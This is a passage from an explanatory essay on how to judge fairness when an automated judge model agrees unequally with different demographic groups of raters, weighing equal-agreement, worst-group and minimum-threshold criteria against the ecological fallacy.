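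The argument for equal agreement is that people who live under the same rules should be able to rely on them equally. The standard objection is that a judge can achieve equality by agreeing less with everyone. Judge Y has no gap, for example, but both groups would be better off with Judge Z. Equality therefore should not be the only aim, because group B gains nothing when the judge disagrees with group A more often.

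Equality still matters when groups compete for something. If a platform uses the judge to decide whose complaints its moderators read first, a mistake in one group's favour pushes the other group's complaints down the queue. A gap is also useful to someone who doesn't value equality for its own sake, because it shows where a better judge might be possible.

Equal agreement percentages can also be the wrong target when raters in one group disagree among themselves more than raters in the other. Closing the gap may then require the judge to match the less divided group less well than it could. Comparing each group's percentage with that group's human ceiling avoids this problem.

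Protecting the worst-matched group rules out levelling down, because making group A worse off never helps. But it can require a large sacrifice from many people for a small gain to a few. It is also sensitive to chance. If a judge agreed equally well with 13 groups and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate would on average be about 3 points below the true figure, so an evaluator who always worked on the lowest group would often be responding to sampling error.

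A sensible compromise is to set a minimum level of agreement for every group and choose the judge with the highest pooled agreement among those that meet it. With a minimum of 70%, X fails and Z beats Y. The minimum can also depend on the human ceiling. If the judge may fall no more than 3 points below each group's ceiling, the moderation judge described earlier passes for white and Asian raters but fails for Black raters, where its agreement is 73% and the ceiling is 77%. A group whose members rarely agree with each other has a low ceiling, so the organisation also needs an absolute minimum. It should set these limits before it sees the results, and people from the affected groups should have a say in them.

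The choice also depends on what the judge is for. If it screens for abuse aimed at Black women, their ratings should count for more than their share of users, because they bear most of the harm when the judge fails. There is no comparable reason to favour any group if the judge checks whether emails sound polite.

A more basic objection is that group averages describe individuals poorly. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite earlier work that warns of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about a person from their group's average. Raters within a group differ widely in how well a judge matches them, as the DICES-350 results showed. In the invented results, agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points among raters in the same group. Even with a 7-point gap between the groups, the judge would agree more with a randomly chosen Black rater than with a randomly chosen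 white rater about three times in ten.

The objection is a good reason not to use group results to predict what a particular person thinks. A platform shouldn't guess a user's race and then apply that group's cut-off. Occhipinti and colleagues point to research showing that people's past ratings predict their judgments better than demographics do, so asking users what they want to see is more accurate and more respectful.

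The breakdown is still useful despite this objection. A figure of 73% for Black raters describes how often the judge disagrees with them as a group, and it can be accurate even if no individual has that rate. Similarly, a drug regulator compares side effects in men and women without assuming that all women react alike. If a platform is nearly twice as likely to leave up a comment that Black users would hide as one that white users would hide, it has a problem it can fix, however much the users in each group differ from one another.
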